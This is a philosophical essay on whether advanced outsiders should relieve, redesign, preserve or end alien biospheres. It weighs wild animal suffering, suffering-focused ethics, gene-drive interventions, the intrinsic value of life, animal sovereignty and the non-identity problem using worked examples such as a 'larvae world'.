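Baum asks people who think human superiority justifies eating other species whether superior aliens could eat humans for the same reason. This test of reversed roles, in which people imagine someone stronger using their own argument against them, is good at exposing bias. For example, someone may believe that a less advanced people will be grateful for outside rule once they understand it. She can imagine the commander of an alien fleet saying the same about humans. If she wouldn't accept the argument from him, she needs a better one or should drop the plan for outside rule.

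The test is much less reliable when the two sides want different things. In their first message, the Babyeaters tell the humans, "You have not kicked us therefore you eat babies." They expect any friendly species to share their custom, and their science fiction has monsters who must be exterminated because they don't eat their children. A Babyeater who imagined failing in this duty might sincerely want others to make him perform it, just as a human who imagined eating her children would want others to stop her. Either side could therefore use the test to justify forcing its own morality on the other. The Superhappies could pass the test too, since they would presumably want someone to take away their pain.

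Haley's rule of treating others as they wish avoids this mistake, but it does not help when parents and children want opposite things. One could instead imagine being any member of the society without knowing which. Rawls used a similar device to choose principles of justice. A Babyeater starts life with about a 1% chance of growing up, which looks like a strong argument against the custom. A devout adult might still say he would accept those odds for the good of the tribe. But he has already survived, and the protests of children about to die are better evidence than his guess at how he would have felt.

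People can also use the test to decide how outsiders should behave before they intervene. If stronger visitors thought a human practice was monstrous, humans would want them to check their translation, listen to the supposed victims, hear the other side, and use no more force than necessary. Some species might find questions more offensive than force, so even these standards may not suit everyone. But visitors who investigate first have at least some chance of finding that out.

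Such visitors would find sentient animals suffering on Earth's factory farms for the benefit of people who could eat something else. If harm to others justifies stopping the Babyeaters, and animals count as others, the visitors would also have a reason to close the farms, a conclusion humans might not like.

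## The case for relieving suffering in alien biospheres

Moen (2016), in *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, estimates that about 700 billion wild birds and mammals are alive at any time, compared with about 25 billion farm animals, and he thinks many of the wild ones suffer at least as much. If he is right, visitors who closed Earth's factory farms would leave most of the planet's animal suffering untouched. Hunger, parasites, cold and predators cause this suffering, so there is nobody to blame or stop. The same is true in the larvae case, where the planet has no people.

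The argument for helping such animals has four premises:

1. Suffering is bad, whoever feels it.
2. Animals that evolve on other worlds would probably suffer.
3. Where most young die early, there may be more suffering than enjoyment.
4. A capable agent could reduce the suffering without committing a greater wrong.

These premises, together with Singer's principle about preventing what is bad, would give outsiders a duty to act. The argument could do without the third premise, since doctors have reason to treat pain even in people whose lives are happy overall. But the balance between suffering and enjoyment affects how urgent the task is, and it matters a great deal to the question of whether the biosphere should exist at all.

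### Pain without a culprit

Moen argues that suffering is bad even when nature causes it. A rock that hits someone on the head causes the same two days of pain whether a man threw it or an avalanche dislodged it, though only throwing it is wrong. He thinks people who object to cruel farming but ignore starvation in the wild are guilty of a "second anthropocentrism", because they care only about the suffering that humans cause.

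Regan thought wildlife managers should let animals be, as if they were "other nations". Moen answers that a tiger is as much an outsider to a gazelle as a human is. Keeping humans out does not help a gazelle that a tiger is attacking.

One could object instead that moral words don't apply to wild nature, since no tiger is unjust. Moen accepts that animals have no duties to one another, but toddlers have no duties either, and things can still go badly for them. Someone who would pull a drowning puppy out of a pond without first asking whether a person had thrown it in already accepts most of the first premise. That person could still believe that wild nature's own value outweighs the animals' pain.

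### Whether alien animals would feel pain

Pearce argues in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of replies to critics of his plan to abolish suffering, that alien animals would probably feel pain. No other atom bonds as carbon does, so he expects life everywhere to begin with carbon, and probably in liquid water. Once organisms have many cells and move about, they need a way to steer towards food and away from injury. A nervous system with a scale running from pleasure to pain does this efficiently, so natural selection would favour one wherever it appeared. Pearce also thinks that only a narrow range of environments can support complex life. Unrelated species in similar environments often evolve similar solutions (convergent evolution), so alien animals may be less exotic than people imagine. He admits that his argument involves "a lot of ifs".

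Others reach a similar conclusion by different routes. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, point out that resources would be limited on other worlds too, and that natural selection would favour the same wasteful ways of reproducing. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper from 2025, treats pain as a useful adaptation that selection would tend to produce again. Punishment seems to guide behaviour better than reward. Missing a reward can also be frustrating, while avoiding a punishment is rarely very pleasant.

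This reasoning shows that alien animals would need some signal of damage, but not that they would feel it. A smoke alarm detects fire without feeling anything, and Pearce himself says that engineers can program robots to act as if they were in pain. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects most alien life to resemble bacteria or plants, and thinks that even intelligent aliens might lack the emotions people care about. He still finds it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to become conscious, because consciousness seems useful for planning, but he wonders whether he is failing to imagine the alternatives.

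Earth offers little evidence, because its animals are related and may have inherited pain from a common ancestor. The octopus is the most helpful example, because if it feels pain and the last ancestor it shared with humans did not, pain has evolved at least twice. With so little evidence, "probably" seems too strong for the second premise, and "quite possibly" would be safer. This uncertainty is a serious weakness in a plan to search the galaxy for suffering animals. It matters less to outsiders who have already arrived, because they can study the animals before deciding what to do.

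### Cosmic rescue missions

Pearce proposes sending self-reproducing robots to find ecosystems full of pain and redesign them. The robots would copy themselves using materials they found at each star. Engineers and physicists have long discussed such machines as a way to explore or settle the galaxy. Pearce expects the project to take millions or tens of millions of years for one galaxy. The accelerating expansion of the universe may put everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies permanently out of reach.

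A correspondent, Tom Murcko, objected that if intelligent life is common, someone more advanced than humans is better placed to relieve suffering in alien biospheres. He also acknowledged that nobody would act if every civilization left the work to a wiser one. Pearce's main reply is that there is no sign of anyone else, and he says "It's up to us" if that is because nobody nearby can travel between stars.

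Pearce argues that non-interference in nature is "no less morally fraught than paternalistic intervention". Someone who sees a toddler drowning can't know that the child won't become the grandfather of a tyrant, but pulls him out anyway. People also began using anaesthetics before they understood all the risks, and he thinks it would have been reckless to refuse them.

This claim is stronger than Pearce needs. Anyone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it will think a botched rescue worse than no attempt. He needs only to show that standing by also requires a justification. His comparison to rescuing a toddler also favors his case, because people have pulled many children out of water and know what usually happens next, but nobody has ever redesigned an ecosystem. The objection that we know too little is better than the objection that his plan is paternalistic, because larvae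 have no considered wishes about their lives for a rescuer to override.

### The arithmetic of early death

In any stable population, only about two of each pair's young live to breed. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, reports that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. Horta and Rozas argue that animals that die soon after birth have barely any chance to enjoy life, and often die painfully, so suffering probably predominates in species with very many young.

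Suppose that in the larvae case each of a pair's 9,998 early deaths involves one hour of pain, and that each of the two survivors has 1,000 hours of equally intense enjoyment. That makes 9,998 hours of pain against 2,000 of enjoyment, a balance of minus 7,998 hours. The two totals are equal when each death hurts for about 12 minutes, and below that the balance is positive. Other changes to the assumptions can also reverse the result:

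| Assumptions | Hours of pain | Hours of enjoyment | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of pain per early death | 9,998 | 2,000 | −7,998 |
| Five minutes of pain per early death | 833 | 2,000 | +1,167 |
| One hour of pain, but nine in ten die before they can feel | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| One hour of pain, after one hour of enjoyment | 9,998 | 11,998 | +2,000 |
| Five minutes of pain, ten times as intense as the enjoyment | 8,332 (weighted) | 2,000 | −6,332 |
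| One hour of pain, but only 200 young per pair | 198 | 2,000 | +1,802 |

The death rate alone settles very little, because the result depends mainly on when the young become sentient, how long they take to die and how intense the pain is. Nobody knows these things well, even for fish and frogs. The sums also leave out any pain the survivors feel and assume that one animal's enjoyment can make up for another's agony.

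In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to settle the matter using evolutionary theory. He supposed that for every animal that breeds, *n* fail, and that success brings enjoyment *E* while failure brings suffering *S*. The larger the gap between the two outcomes, *E* + *S*, the harder an animal will try, so selection favours a large gap. But intense feelings use up resources, and each further increase in intensity uses more than the last. Ng concluded that total suffering, *nS*, would exceed total enjoyment, *E*.

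In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in the model. With the error corrected, the conclusion no longer followed, and either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. When failure is common, making it painful takes more resources in total, so selection should make each failure hurt less. In a simplified version, the balance depends on how fast the resources needed for a feeling rise with its intensity. If *c* is the amount needed for a given intensity, selection favours the point where *c*′(*E*) = *n* × *c*′(*S*). At that point, slightly increasing the survivor's enjoyment (*E*) takes as many resources as slightly increasing the suffering (*S*) in each of the *n* failures. If doubling a feeling's intensity takes four times the resources, *E* equals *nS*, and the balance is zero however many young die. If doubling takes eight times the resources, suffering in the larvae case, with 4,999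 deaths per survivor, is about 71 times enjoyment. If it takes less than four times, enjoyment exceeds suffering.

Nobody has measured these costs, but the corrected model casts doubt on the assumption that a larva's pain is as intense as an adult's enjoyment. Newborn animals may, however, inherit a pain system that suits adults. Sivula describes the whole question as still debated. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that several authors give weak reasons for believing wild animals have good lives overall, but it concludes only that the matter is uncertain. That may be enough to oppose creating new biospheres, which is the paper's aim, but ending an existing one would require much better evidence.

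### What suffering-focused ethics adds

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. On all of these views, the larvae's pain matters a great deal, but the views differ on whether the survivors' enjoyment can make up for it.

The mildest version gives suffering extra weight. If each death hurts for five minutes, the larvae world has 833 hours of pain and 2,000 hours of enjoyment. Someone who gives pain triple weight will count it as about 2,500 hours and judge the world bad overall. Enough additional enjoyment could still outweigh the pain.

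On a threshold version, enjoyment can outweigh ordinary pain but never agony. The length of each death then matters much less than whether a larva can feel agony. If it can, the enjoyment of a million survivors couldn't outweigh the agony of one larva that a parasite eats from the inside. The strictest version, usually called negative utilitarianism, gives enjoyment no weight, so the survivors' 2,000 hours don't count.

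According to another view, people have a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. Each generation of larvae consists of new beings, so on this view the bad lives to come give a reason to stop the process, and the good lives of future survivors give no reason to continue it.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found an implication of simply adding up happiness and suffering that leads some people to these views. If enough small pleasures can outweigh any amount of torment, then for any paradise in which nobody suffers, there is a world that counts as better in which a huge population lives in torment and a far larger one has lives barely worth living. Counting suffering three times doesn't avoid this implication, because tripling the number of barely good lives makes up for the extra weight, but the threshold and strict versions do avoid it.

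These views have their own difficulties. Taken literally, negative utilitarianism implies that a flourishing planet would be better empty if even one of its inhabitants ever felt a brief, mild pain. The threshold version avoids this, but it has to set the threshold somewhere, and a second of pain just above it would then matter more than a century of pain just below it in every animal on the planet. That is hard to believe when the two pains feel almost the same. Giving extra weight to suffering is easier to accept than either view, though it still faces Arrhenius's problem.

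### What rescuers could aim for

Curing disease would, on its own, change very little in the larvae case. If cures let 100 of every 10,000 young survive to breed, the population would grow fiftyfold in each generation until the food ran out. Hunger would then kill the young that the cures had saved. Treatment can still help if it replaces a terrible death with a milder one. *Editing Nature* (Johannsen 2020) supports a proposal by the biologist Kevin Esvelt to wipe out a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals. If the fly isn't sentient, as Johannsen assumes, this would benefit the mammals without taking away anything that matters to the flies.

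Limiting births would reduce the number of animals that die young. If each pair had ten young instead of 10,000, the pain would fall from 9,998 hours to eight. But two in ten would then have to survive instead of two in 10,000, or the species would die out. Parents would have to start caring for their young, and animals that now eat the larvae would need other food. Johannsen hopes for smaller litters, more devoted parents, and predators that become herbivores. He accepts that each change would need others to offset its side effects, and that some may be impossible.

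Johannsen would make the changes with gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. Researchers have already used gene drives to spread engineered traits through laboratory insect populations. Outsiders would release a few edited animals, and the edit would spread as they bred. The alternatives people usually imagine, such as fencing off predators or giving contraceptives to whole populations, would restrict every generation. Johannsen argues that a gene drive would mainly harm a few laboratory animals at the start and leave the others free. He also describes drives that stop spreading after some generations, which would allow a local trial. Alien heredity might work quite differently, so rescuers might need to invent an equivalent.

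Another option is to change what the animals feel. Geneticists have bred mice that still sense pain but seem to mind it less. Johannsen ranks this option second to changing behaviour. He says that suffering teaches animals to avoid danger, and that losing it might also dull their pleasures. A life without suffering wouldn't necessarily be good either. He suggests removing the capacity to suffer only in the first weeks of life, when most deaths happen.

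That seems the best fit for the larvae case. It would remove most of the 9,998 hours of pain while leaving births, predators and food supplies roughly as they were, and the few survivors would grow up with their full range of feeling. But it might not last. If early pain does help some young to survive, any mutants that regained it would leave more descendants, and the outsiders would have to repeat the treatment.

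Whether such a plan meets the fourth premise depends partly on how well outsiders can predict its side effects. Apart from those side effects, the plan does not seem to involve a greater wrong. Experiments would harm some animals, but Johannsen thinks that only a very strict opponent of harming some to help others would reject them if trillions of other animals were likely to benefit. He adds that the experiments would be unjustified if success were unlikely.

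### Ending the biosphere

On the original figures, the larvae world has a balance of −7,998 hours for every breeding pair, while an empty planet has a balance of zero. If only the total counts, painlessly ending the biosphere would be an improvement. Pearce mentions that science fiction writers have imagined "berserker probes" that sterilise every living world they find, though not out of compassion.

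The four premises justify ending the biosphere only if doing so is better than every other way of helping. If outsiders removed the pain of early death, each pair's descendants would still have 2,000 hours of enjoyment, and anyone who gives enjoyment any weight should prefer that to an empty planet. Agents skilled enough to end a biosphere painlessly may well be skilled enough to remove that pain instead. For negative utilitarians, however, the two outcomes are equally good, and an empty planet is safer because pain can't return to it. They have no obvious reason not to end the biosphere, and many people will take that as a reason to reject their view.

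Defenders of animal rights object to killing wild animals. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* discusses what it calls the logger argument, that anyone who opposes creating more wild animals must also want to kill the existing ones. It replies that a person can think it wrong to conceive a child she plans to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. Nearly all existing animals try to stay alive, and killing them goes against that.

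Outsiders could end a biosphere without killing any animals, by sterilising them and letting them live out their lives. Johannsen objects that this would deprive some animals of the chance to raise young. That is a loss for an elephant, but it would hardly affect an animal that lays 10,000 eggs and leaves them. So the appeal to rights is weakest for species that produce vast numbers of larvae, where suffering seems to outweigh happiness the most. Johannsen's better argument is that a world with many flourishing animals is preferable to one with few.

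Moral uncertainty is a stronger reason not to end the biosphere. Suppose the outsiders are 80% sure that it should end. If they end it and are wrong, they will have irreversibly destroyed every good life it would have held, perhaps including those of persons yet to evolve. If they remove early pain instead, they get most of what they wanted and can still change their minds. The same uncertainty favours relief that they can stop or reverse over doing nothing, since another 10,000 young per pair will hatch while they think it over.

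People who disagree about these questions may also have to share a mission. Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, advises others who do so to bargain with those who want life to spread. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better by cooperating over time. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never cheated first. A crew divided over the larvae world could agree to keep the biosphere but remove the pain of early death. Those who value the biosphere for its own sake would keep nearly all of it, and those who care most about suffering would get far more than they could expect from a fight. If one faction secretly sterilised the planet, nobody would again trust people who talked about reducing suffering.

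### Would expansion relieve more suffering than it caused?

A civilization able to rescue alien animals could also create new ones. Tomasik put the chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduced at about 70%, ignoring any happiness it might add. He doubts that there are many suffering aliens to find, or that humanity would pay to help them. Environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and others would want something in return, such as mining rights. Spreading Earth's life seems easier, and Earth's animals are known to be able to suffer.

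Tomasik (2014) considers how space settlers might spread suffering by making planets habitable and stocking them with wildlife, or by building virtual worlds whose animals have minds detailed enough to suffer. The chemist Michael Mautner has proposed maximising the total mass of living things over time, measured in kilogram-years, and the larvae world would count as a success by that standard.

Tomasik expects colonization to increase suffering even if every habitable planet held suffering animals that humans were determined to help. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Settlers who used much more of that energy for computing could run vastly more minds than any biosphere holds. If even a small share of those minds suffered, their suffering could exceed all that the settlers had relieved.

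Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They argue that preventing human extinction is good in expectation, and that people with suffering-focused views have reasons to agree. Humanity's descendants might relieve suffering on other worlds, and if humans died out, someone worse might settle the same region of space. In a rough calculation about rescue, they assume that future agents will devote 40 times as much to aims people would endorse on reflection as to directly opposed aims.

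Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, thinks this ratio is far too optimistic. He argues that the values most likely to spread through space are those that favour creating more life, and that people who hold them might try to help an alien planet by filling it with more animals. He would allow a ratio of ten to one at most, which is enough to reverse the result of their calculation. He also notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million Earth-like planets adds one Earth of wild animals in expectation. Still, he accepts that possible rescues count somewhat in favour of human survival.

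The danger of worse settlers is easier to quantify. Suppose that humans would cause half a unit of suffering by colonizing a region and aliens would cause one unit. Human colonization is then the lesser evil only if the probability that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. Tomasik adds a 50% chance that compassionate humans lose control of the expansion, which would make it as bad as the aliens'. This raises the expected harm to 0.75 units and the required probability to above 75%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the probability that aliens would come at about 30%. At that figure, alien settlers would have to be more than three times as bad as humans for human colonization to be the lesser evil, and nobody has evidence about how compassionate alien settlers would be.

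These are guesses about what a civilization would do over millions of years, and neither side can have much confidence in them. They also have little bearing on what travellers who have already reached the larvae world should do. Someone can accept Tomasik's 70% estimate, regret that the ship was launched, and still think its crew should relieve the larvae's pain and refuse to stock the next planet with animals.

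## Reasons to leave an alien biosphere as it is

Suppose the crew above the larvae world have a treatment that removes the pain of early death, and they are certain it will work without side effects. Then neither ignorance nor the idea that nature should take its course gives them a reason to hold back. Someone on board could still object that the life below is valuable as it is, that the planet belongs to the animals living there, or that persons could evolve there one day.

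### Life as something valuable in itself

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, argues that humans ought to preserve "projects of formed integrity, wherever found". He uses "project" to mean something that nature has built up into a distinct form with its own history, such as a species, a canyon on Mars or Jupiter's Great Red Spot. His rough test for a place is whether it deserves a proper name for what it is, and not just because mapmakers need one. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on one of the Moon's lava plains, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more history to preserve. He accepts that people may explore and even exploit space within such limits.

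If Rolston's principle can cover a crater, it easily covers an ocean of microbes. But the principle does not depend on whether anything fares well or badly, which makes it awkward to apply to the larvae case. A parasite that eats larvae from the inside also has a distinct form and a long history, so the principle gives a reason to preserve it. Rolston allows that a new organism might be bad if it ruined its ecosystem, but a parasite can torment its hosts for millions of years without doing that.

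In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, the theologian Ted Peters rejects arguments that derive what is good from nature. He starts from the fact that only living things can experience and appreciate the good. Extending intrinsic value to microbes requires a further argument, because a microbe appreciates nothing. Similarly, only people can compose symphonies, but that is no reason to admire someone as a composer if they have never composed anything. One could answer that microbes may have descendants who appreciate the good, but that argument rests on the value of the descendants, not of the microbes themselves.

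The ethicist Richard Randolph and the NASA planetary scientist Christopher McKay hold in *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life* (2011) that every organism has value in itself because, like humans, it is alive. They draw on Cockell, who attributes "interests" to microbes because they swim towards food and away from harmful chemicals. Persson's objection to biocentrism, that an organism can move without caring about anything, applies here too. Cockell concedes in *Planetary protection* that the value of a single microbe can only be theoretical, so in practice his principle protects populations and communities.

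The philosopher Kelly Smith thinks that spreading intrinsic value so widely makes it useless, because people may not trade away things that have it. He would reserve it for rational beings. He imagines himself dying of thirst in a lifeboat with his son and his dog, Cleo, and says that Cleo must go overboard. Randolph and McKay agree, though only as a last resort. But they reply that if Cleo were his daughter, all three would have intrinsic value and Smith would have no way to choose. They are right that people need some way to weigh valuable things against one another, even if only rational beings have intrinsic value. This removes Smith's reason for reserving it for them, but it doesn't show that microbes have it.

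In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković offers no theory of value, but he doubts that humanity's descendants have any moral right to influence alien biospheres, let alone supplant or destroy them. Settlers would probably have to replace the local ecosystems with their own, and keeping a few native species in reserves would not make up for losing those ecosystems. He thinks the need to survive might excuse this, but he argues that an advanced civilization can live well on the resources of its own planetary system and so would not need to expand. He does not object to tiny research probes that can't contaminate anything.

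"Influence" would cover the crew's treatment as well as conquest, but Ćirković's argument is about civilizations that take over other worlds for their own benefit. The argument is good against them, because people who want to destroy something irreplaceable should have to show that they need to. It is much weaker against a crew who want nothing from the planet and would leave every species in place.

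### Helping Martian life to flourish

Carl Sagan wrote that if there is life on Mars, humans should do nothing with the planet, because "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes." McKay values Martian microbes just as highly but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The Conversation quotes him as saying that their rights oblige humans to help them achieve "global diversity and stability". According to Nautilus' *The Thorny Ethics of Making Alien Planets Habitable*, he wants people to use technology to help any native life survive, and to change the whole planet so that this life can diversify. *Should We Remake Mars in Earth's Image?* calls this "Mars renovation". Unlike terraforming, which would make Mars more like Earth, renovation would try to revive whatever native life had survived in a few sheltered places.

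Sagan and McKay can disagree this much because there are two ways to value something. A woman who values friendship can be loyal to her own friends, or she can try to bring about as much friendship in the world as possible, even if this leaves her no time for them. Sagan's attitude to Martian life is like loyalty, so he would leave it alone. Randolph and McKay instead choose the goal of protecting and expanding the richness and diversity of life. They think fixed duties work badly across species, since a rule against harm can't apply in the same way to people and to the animals people eat.

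They admit that it would be hard to know how best to assist alien life. Even with perfect knowledge, it isn't clear what would count as helping a microbe. Suppose humans warm Mars, and the organisms from one cold aquifer die out after giving rise to a thousand new species on the surface. Diversity has increased, but the organisms that humans set out to help no longer exist. Unlike a sick child who receives treatment, the microbes can't be made better off in a way that matters to them.

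The goal also has consequences that some of its supporters may not like. If richness and diversity are the standard, the larvae world is a great success, parasites included, and outsiders might have a reason to stock other planets the same way. Rolston would probably object to renovating Mars too, since making it warm and wet would destroy landscapes he wants to preserve, and he says people shouldn't condemn Mars for failing to be Earth.

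People who value life in Sagan's way have a reason not to destroy or redesign a biosphere. Those who value it in McKay's way also have a reason not to destroy it, unless something richer will replace it, but they may favour redesign. Neither group has much reason to oppose the crew's treatment. It changes one evolved trait for the first weeks of life, so someone who wants every trait left as evolution made it could object, but that loss is small compared with thousands of painful deaths for every pair of adults.

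### The microbe case

In the microbe case, nothing in the ocean can suffer, so no pain counts against leaving it alone. Randolph and McKay would start by studying the organisms without contact, to learn what they need and how their ecosystem supports them. Scientists could then take samples, as long as they didn't endanger a species or the ecosystem. Randolph and McKay also point out that any killing would be optional, since nobody has to go to Mars.

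The Conversation considers a harder case, in which scientists have answered their most pressing questions about Martian microbes, and mining or terraforming would greatly benefit humanity but might wipe the microbes out. It argues that humans have especially high moral value, while it is unclear whether microbes have any beyond their usefulness to people, so humans should come first where no compromise is possible. It calls the opposite view "Mariomania", but still supports strong precautions at the start, partly because the microbes would be so valuable to science.

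That seems right when people have to choose. If refugees from a dying star can reach only this ocean, they should settle there, and even Ćirković might agree. But a mining company that could get the same metals from a lifeless moon should mine there instead. Settlers usually have somewhere else to live, so they seldom face the seemingly easy choice between a second Earth and a few microbes. The sceptics and the defenders of microbes disagree mainly about the cases in between, such as a settlement that would make a billion comfortable people somewhat more comfortable.

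The settlers could offer to keep living samples in tanks, which would preserve much of what scientists want from the microbes. Sagan and Ćirković would still see a loss, because an ocean in which life has been evolving for billions of years is more than a set of organisms. People who think microbes have no moral status might also see a loss, since they can value such an ocean for its own sake, as Persson's owner values her vase. But they would find it hard to argue that the loss outweighs a large benefit to beings who can feel.

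How much is lost also depends on where the life came from. McKay attaches special importance to a "second genesis", an origin of life separate from Earth's. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* explains that meteors may instead have carried organisms from one planet to the other. In that case, humans would probably have less to learn from Martian life, and terraforming Mars would be ethically similar to colonizing an ecosystem on Earth where nobody lived. Destroying a second genesis would be a greater loss because it would be the only known life unrelated to our own.

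This makes the value of the ocean depend partly on how many others there are. Randolph and McKay accept something similar when they say that throwing Cleo overboard wouldn't undermine their goal, because Earth has plenty of dogs. The first alien microbes anyone finds would be extremely valuable. If outsiders had already catalogued 10,000 oceans with much the same life, a weaker reason would justify using the next one.

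Suppose the ocean is slowly freezing and everything in it will die within a million years. McKay would want outsiders to warm it, and Sagan might say that it isn't theirs to warm. If microbes have no interests, outsiders wrong nobody whether or not they step in. Warming the ocean would then be like restoring an old painting, which is worth doing if someone cares enough but isn't a duty, as saving a drowning child is.

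### Do the animals own the planet?

The animals in the larvae case can feel, so they might have claims of their own against outsiders. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that humans should think about animals in political terms. Domesticated animals would be fellow citizens, and city animals such as pigeons would be residents without full citizenship. Wild animals that live apart from humans would form sovereign communities, with a right to their territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans who clear a forest as if nobody lived there make the same mistake as colonial powers, which often declared inhabited land empty.

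Donaldson and Kymlicka consider a community sovereign if it is competent to look after itself, even if it has no political institutions. Wild animals generally meet this standard because they know what to eat, what to avoid and where to shelter. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't count predation and hunger as signs that the community has failed, because these are part of the setting wild animals live in. They allow humans to rescue single animals, and to help in some disasters, if the community can still run itself afterwards. But they oppose permanent management because it would turn free animals into wards.

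On this view, outsiders may not settle the larvae world, sterilise its animals or turn its predators into herbivores. The crew's treatment is harder to classify. The crew would be managing the planet if they had to return every year. But if they released the treatment once and left, the animals would go on hunting, hiding and breeding as before, and the act would be more like vaccinating a foreign population than governing it.

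The philosopher Oscar Horta replied to Donaldson and Kymlicka in 2013 that wild animals do not form competent communities when nearly all their young die. If a human state lost nearly all its children to hunger and violence, nobody would call it competent, and other states would think they ought to help. Horta also doubts that most of these animals live in communities at all. A larva that hatches alone in a pond, for example, has no group to protect or teach it.

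Donaldson and Kymlicka want sovereignty to protect the interests of individual animals, and only two in 10,000 of these larvae live to breed. Horta's reply therefore succeeds in the larvae case, although a defender of sovereignty could say that the species' survival for millions of years is a kind of competence. The reply is much weaker for elephants or wolves, which live in groups, care for their young and raise a far larger share of them. If a planet had both kinds of animal, outsiders might owe the herd animals an independence that would not benefit the larvae.

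Horta's reply also defeats only part of the claim. When a government collapses and its people are starving, neighbours may send food but may not annex the country. Similarly, animals that can't keep their young alive still need their habitat, and outsiders who take it harm them. So even where the claim to competence fails, the claim to territory still rules out colonization, though not help.

The philosopher Clare Palmer argues in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) that people must not harm any sentient animal but owe assistance mainly to those they have made vulnerable. She compares thousands of wildebeest that drowned crossing a river in Kenya with a group of neglected horses on an English farm. In her view, people owed the horses food and care because they had bred and confined them, but onlookers had no similar duty to rescue the wildebeest, since nobody had put them in the river.

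Palmer's view would excuse a crew who left the larvae alone, because they did nothing to cause the deaths, but it wouldn't forbid the treatment. If the crew's landing poisoned a lake, however, they would have to help the animals that lived there, because they had caused the harm. A civilization that had seeded the planet might be responsible for every generation of larvae that followed.

The weakness of this view is easier to see with a single animal. If a hiker found a fawn stuck in a shallow stream and could lift it out in ten seconds, most people would think badly of her for walking on, even though she didn't put it there. Palmer could say that the hiker was unkind but didn't fail in a duty. That answer may be enough when helping is difficult, but it sounds like an excuse when helping is as easy as it is for the crew.

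### Persons who have not evolved yet

In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford asks when in Earth's past, if ever, it would have become wrong for aliens to colonize the planet. He notes that colonization would probably have prevented humans from evolving, but doesn't answer the question.

When it would have become wrong for aliens to colonize Earth depends on what makes colonization wrong. If microbes have value in themselves, it was wrong from the time life began, more than three billion years ago. If only sentient beings count, it became wrong when animals first felt pain, perhaps half a billion years ago. If only persons count, and future persons have no claim before they exist, colonists could have taken the planet until a few hundred thousand or perhaps a few million years ago. Many people will feel that this last answer leaves something out,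 because humanity would never have existed.

Randolph and McKay appeal to that feeling. Under their "cosmic Golden Rule", humans should treat weaker alien life as they would want stronger aliens to treat life on Earth. They imagine aliens visiting Earth several billion years ago and disrupting evolution so badly that humans never appeared. SAPIENS similarly asks whether people should protect living things and landscapes for what they "might become someday". Rolston's rules include respecting places that may support life in a future epoch.

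However, being glad to exist is a poor guide to what visitors should have done, because any history that leads to persons leads to persons who are glad of it. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, which made room for mammals and eventually for humans. Visitors who deflected it would have saved vast numbers of animals from burning or starving, but humans would probably not exist. By the reasoning of the cosmic Golden Rule, the visitors should have let it hit. But if the dinosaurs had lived on and some had evolved into persons, those persons would be glad the visitors had deflected the asteroid.

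The more basic question is whether beings who don't exist can have a claim at all. Some future people clearly can. A man who buries leaking poison wrongs the girl who drinks it 200 years later, because she will exist and be ill. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed why other cases are harder. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

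Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its resources, and people 300 years later have lives that are poor but still worth living. They can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Yet the policy seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He concluded that an act can make the future worse even if it makes nobody worse off.

The crew's treatment would change which larvae survived and bred, so any persons who evolved 50 million years later would be different individuals from those who would have evolved without it. Those who did evolve would have no complaint, since they would owe their existence to the treatment, and the others would never exist to complain. If outsiders sterilized or colonized the planet, they might prevent native persons from evolving at all, but again they would have deprived nobody of a life. Possible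 persons therefore seem to have no claim of their own.

There could still be a reason of the kind Parfit had in mind, if a universe with those persons would be better than one without them. But that would be an odd reason to leave the planet alone, because if what matters is that persons exist, colonists could supply billions of them within a few centuries, instead of waiting 100 million years for a species that may never appear. Crawford also asks whether there might be a duty to spread life to places that have none. Anyone who counts missing persons as a loss has reason to take that duty seriously, and fulfilling it would require a great deal of interference.

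A defender of waiting could reply that native persons would be something new, with minds and cultures that colonists couldn't replace. This is a better argument, and it resembles the case for protecting a second genesis. It supports keeping colonists off some promising planets, but it doesn't seem to require leaving every planet alone, since most may never produce anyone.

The value of a future civilization would also have to outweigh the suffering during the wait for it to evolve. Suppose the larvae world has a billion breeding pairs, a new generation every year, and about 8,000 hours more pain than enjoyment for each pair, as in the original figures. Over 100 million years, the excess comes to 8 × 10²⁰ hours. A civilization of ten billion people who enjoyed every hour of their lives would need about nine million years to match it. If the chance that such people would ever evolve were one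 in 100, they would have to last about 900 million years for the expected totals to be equal. As in the earlier sums, shorter deaths could reverse the result.

The arithmetic also works only if one being's happiness can make up for another's pain. The larvae would get nothing from the civilization their deaths led to. Few people would let a child burn today because her death would lead to a happy city in a million years. On the suffering-focused views that rule out trading agony for enjoyment, no amount of happiness in a future civilization could justify waiting for it.

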